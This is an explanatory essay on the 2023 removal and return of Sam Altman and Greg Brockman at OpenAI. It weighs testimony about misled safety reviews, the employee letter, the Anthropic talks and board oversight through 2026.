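OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI launched the following March. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account.

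Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its search engine Bing, without the DSB's clearance. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker investigation, says that OpenAI had advised against the test. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The article also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. The complaint against Altman therefore depends on whether he had found out by the date of the meeting.

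The third allegation comes from a section of the Altman memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive who Sutskever believed was general counsel at the time. Sutskever alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether Kwon thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, had to go through the DSB. Under questioning in 2025, Sutskever conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. He also said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but realized in hindsight that he had not known.

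Murati, however, took part in the conversation. She testified that Altman had not told her the truth about legal clearance for a new model, apparently referring to the same episode. Her first-hand testimony supports the claim that he misled her, but it does not establish that the model was released without review.

Musk's lawyer put that stronger claim to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side had hired. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. The lawyer had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer is not evidence of what Altman did.

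### Safety or trust

Most people who learned the directors' reasons have said that safety was not the cause. Shear, who took over as chief executive that weekend, wrote in a post that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models. In the same post, he promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days, according to Fortune (2023). Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, Fortune reported.

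Taylor later said the WilmerHale review had concluded that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", in a statement quoted by Gupta in Entrepreneur. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, he and Summers also wrote in The Economist that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement". These claims differ, because a safety concern could have influenced the directors without making Altman's removal necessary.

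Murati's testimony that her concerns were "completely management related" points the same way, but it covers only what she told the directors. They could hear a complaint about management and draw a conclusion about safety from it. Sutskever seems to have done so. He told another director that he did not think Altman should have "his finger on the button", meaning control of a future AI that might surpass human abilities. During the weekend negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", as Field reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level AI that OpenAI was founded to build.)

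McCauley's evidence connects the two explanations. She testified that the nonprofit structure was designed to resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The independent directors did not build the models and could not test them. If Altman told them the DSB had approved three features when it had approved one, they had lost their main way of knowing what was safe, whether or not the other two features were harmful.

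This account fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no, but it can be applied too broadly. By the same reasoning, almost any dishonesty by the head of an AI company would count as a safety problem, and some of the directors' complaints, such as Altman's personal ownership of OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, had little to do with safety. The directors' worries about AI explain why they thought his honesty mattered so much. There is little sign that they and Altman disagreed about how fast to develop AI or which models to release.

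### Brockman and the safety complaints

There is much less evidence about Brockman, and most of it comes from TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), another summary of Hagey's account. According to this summary, the board deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add as a director, and Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the independent directors' candidates. One candidate came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The summary also says that neither man mentioned the India test during a six-hour board meeting.

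The digest is a weak source because it misspells McCauley's name and the other two summaries mention only Altman's silence about India. Even if Brockman stayed silent, he may not have known about the test.

The claim about candidates matters more, because it would make Brockman a participant in a dispute over who should oversee safety. That dispute was also about control, because by autumn 2023 adding an outside safety expert to the board would have given the independent directors a majority. Brockman could have objected to the candidates for that reason, or because he thought they were unsuitable.

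Brockman told Stratechery that he had run a weekly reading group on AI safety at Stripe before OpenAI existed. None of the directors has publicly cited safety as a reason for removing him, and what is known of the Brockman memo concerns bullying and his conduct as a manager. There is no direct evidence that he evaded a safety review in 2023 or argued with the directors about whether a model was safe.

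### Why the decision did not hold

The four directors had the votes to remove both men, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. The company depended on a few hundred people who knew how to build its models and could find work elsewhere. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the episode, and that Nadella forced the board to give in by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. An engineer who quit alone in protest would have taken a large personal risk, but the employee letter let nearly everyone threaten to leave at once, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk.

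Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive was about to close a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let many of them sell shares, some for millions of dollars. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. Staff who wanted to sell therefore had a reason to sign the letter whatever they thought of him. They also had a reason not to want to carry out its threat to leave, since shares in a company that had lost its staff would have been worth little.

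No one can say how many signed for the money. Sutskever, who also owned shares, testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He said he had come to believe OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

Brockman added to the pressure, first by resigning. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Brockman and Altman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." This is hearsay, but if the reports were accurate, the two men were giving staff an explanation while the directors offered almost none. Sutskever had officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019, and Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office to reconsider. He had changed sides by Monday, though he has not said that her appeal was the reason.

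### Toner's remark and the Anthropic talks

The employee letter alleged that the directors had said letting OpenAI perish "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified in his deposition that Toner made the remark at a meeting between the board and executives. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly than that.

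Toner's answer was defensible as a statement about the charity's duties. OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that its mission came before their returns, and a charity set up to make AI benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a company that endangers that aim. It is less clear that the answer applied in November 2023. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The directors had not shown the executives that OpenAI was dangerous enough for its collapse to be better for humanity. Employees heard the remark as indifference to their jobs and work.

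Toner's other comments suggest that she did not want OpenAI to fail. She described the board's choice as either "Control Z", meaning undoing the dismissal, or "the company falls apart". The directors then chose to undo the dismissal.

Sutskever testified that on 18 or 19 November the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Press reports at the time said OpenAI's directors had approached Anthropic, but Sutskever said he did not know which side had initiated the talks. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

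Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the merger proposal, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. A merger might have kept OpenAI's technology under people the directors trusted on safety, but it would have done little to calm the staff. It would also have put Dario Amodei, who had once wanted Brockman fired, in charge of OpenAI, giving Brockman even less reason to return.

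### A correction or a defeat

Altman's supporters can argue that the directors made a bad decision in haste, and that staff and partners corrected it. The people who worked with Altman and Brockman every day wanted them back, and Murati still opposed the dismissal after the directors explained it to her.

Toner and McCauley draw the opposite lesson. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", Hetzner reported. The way Altman's side chose the new board supports their view. During the crisis, Altman texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation, and OpenAI ended up with that board. The departing directors got the inquiry they had demanded, but Altman, who was under investigation, had helped choose the people in charge of it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety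 at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

The two views are compatible. The staff may have been right that the directors made a mistake, but most of them did not know the directors' reasons when they signed the letter threatening to quit. The threat would probably have worked even if the board had had excellent reasons for firing Altman. After November 2023, any director who wanted to dismiss him had to consider whether the employees would allow it.

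### Oversight since 2023

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, so OpenAI's chief executive again sat on the body that supervised him. Brockman's influence now came from his job and his relationship with Altman.

Two months later Brockman had to defend the company's record on safety. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which worked on keeping future superhuman AI under control. Leike wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that management had not given his team the resources it had promised. Brockman answered on X the next day. He thanked Leike and said he wanted to explain the thinking behind OpenAI's "overall strategy" because the departure had prompted questions. He was speaking for the management that Leike had accused, and his reply presented Leike's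 complaint as a question about strategy.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. It also has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. These formal powers are considerable, but the old board had strong formal powers too, and the foundation would face the same difficulty if staff and investors united against it.

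The foundation also owns a large part of the company. At the 2026 trial, a lawyer for OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $200 billion and asked Schizer what part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the foundation could have had more, because it had given up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it received in return. The stake pays for charitable work, but it also gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid anything that would damage the company, such as dismissing a popular chief executive.

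Brockman gained most of his current authority in 2026. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *OpenAI*, last updated in July, shows him reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By August he was effectively running the company day to day, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. He oversaw its consumer and business products and its huge computing infrastructure programme, after taking over many departed executives' duties. Field's article traces his authority partly to November 2023, when he resigned while nobody knew whether Altman would return, which showed Altman that he could trust him.

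Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who called Brockman "a founder in founder mode". The heads of ethics and of safety systems also left that summer, though Axios does not attribute their departures to him. He does have a say over who stays. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported in November that he had phoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. As the report's title suggests, Brockman is now directly linked to a safety dispute, which he was not in 2023.

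Formally, Altman can overrule Brockman, and the board can act through Altman or against both men. But Altman has relied on Brockman since the crisis, and the directors know that three of the four board members who removed Brockman as chairman lost their own seats soon afterward.

Employees, who helped to bring Brockman back in 2023, have shown that they can still restrain him. He had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that spends on elections on behalf of the AI industry, and was expected to give another $25 million. In autumn 2026 he told staff that he had no plans to make the second donation and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). A day after that report, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the staff's part in his decision.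 The dispute was over political spending, so it does not show that employees could stop him from releasing a model they thought unsafe.
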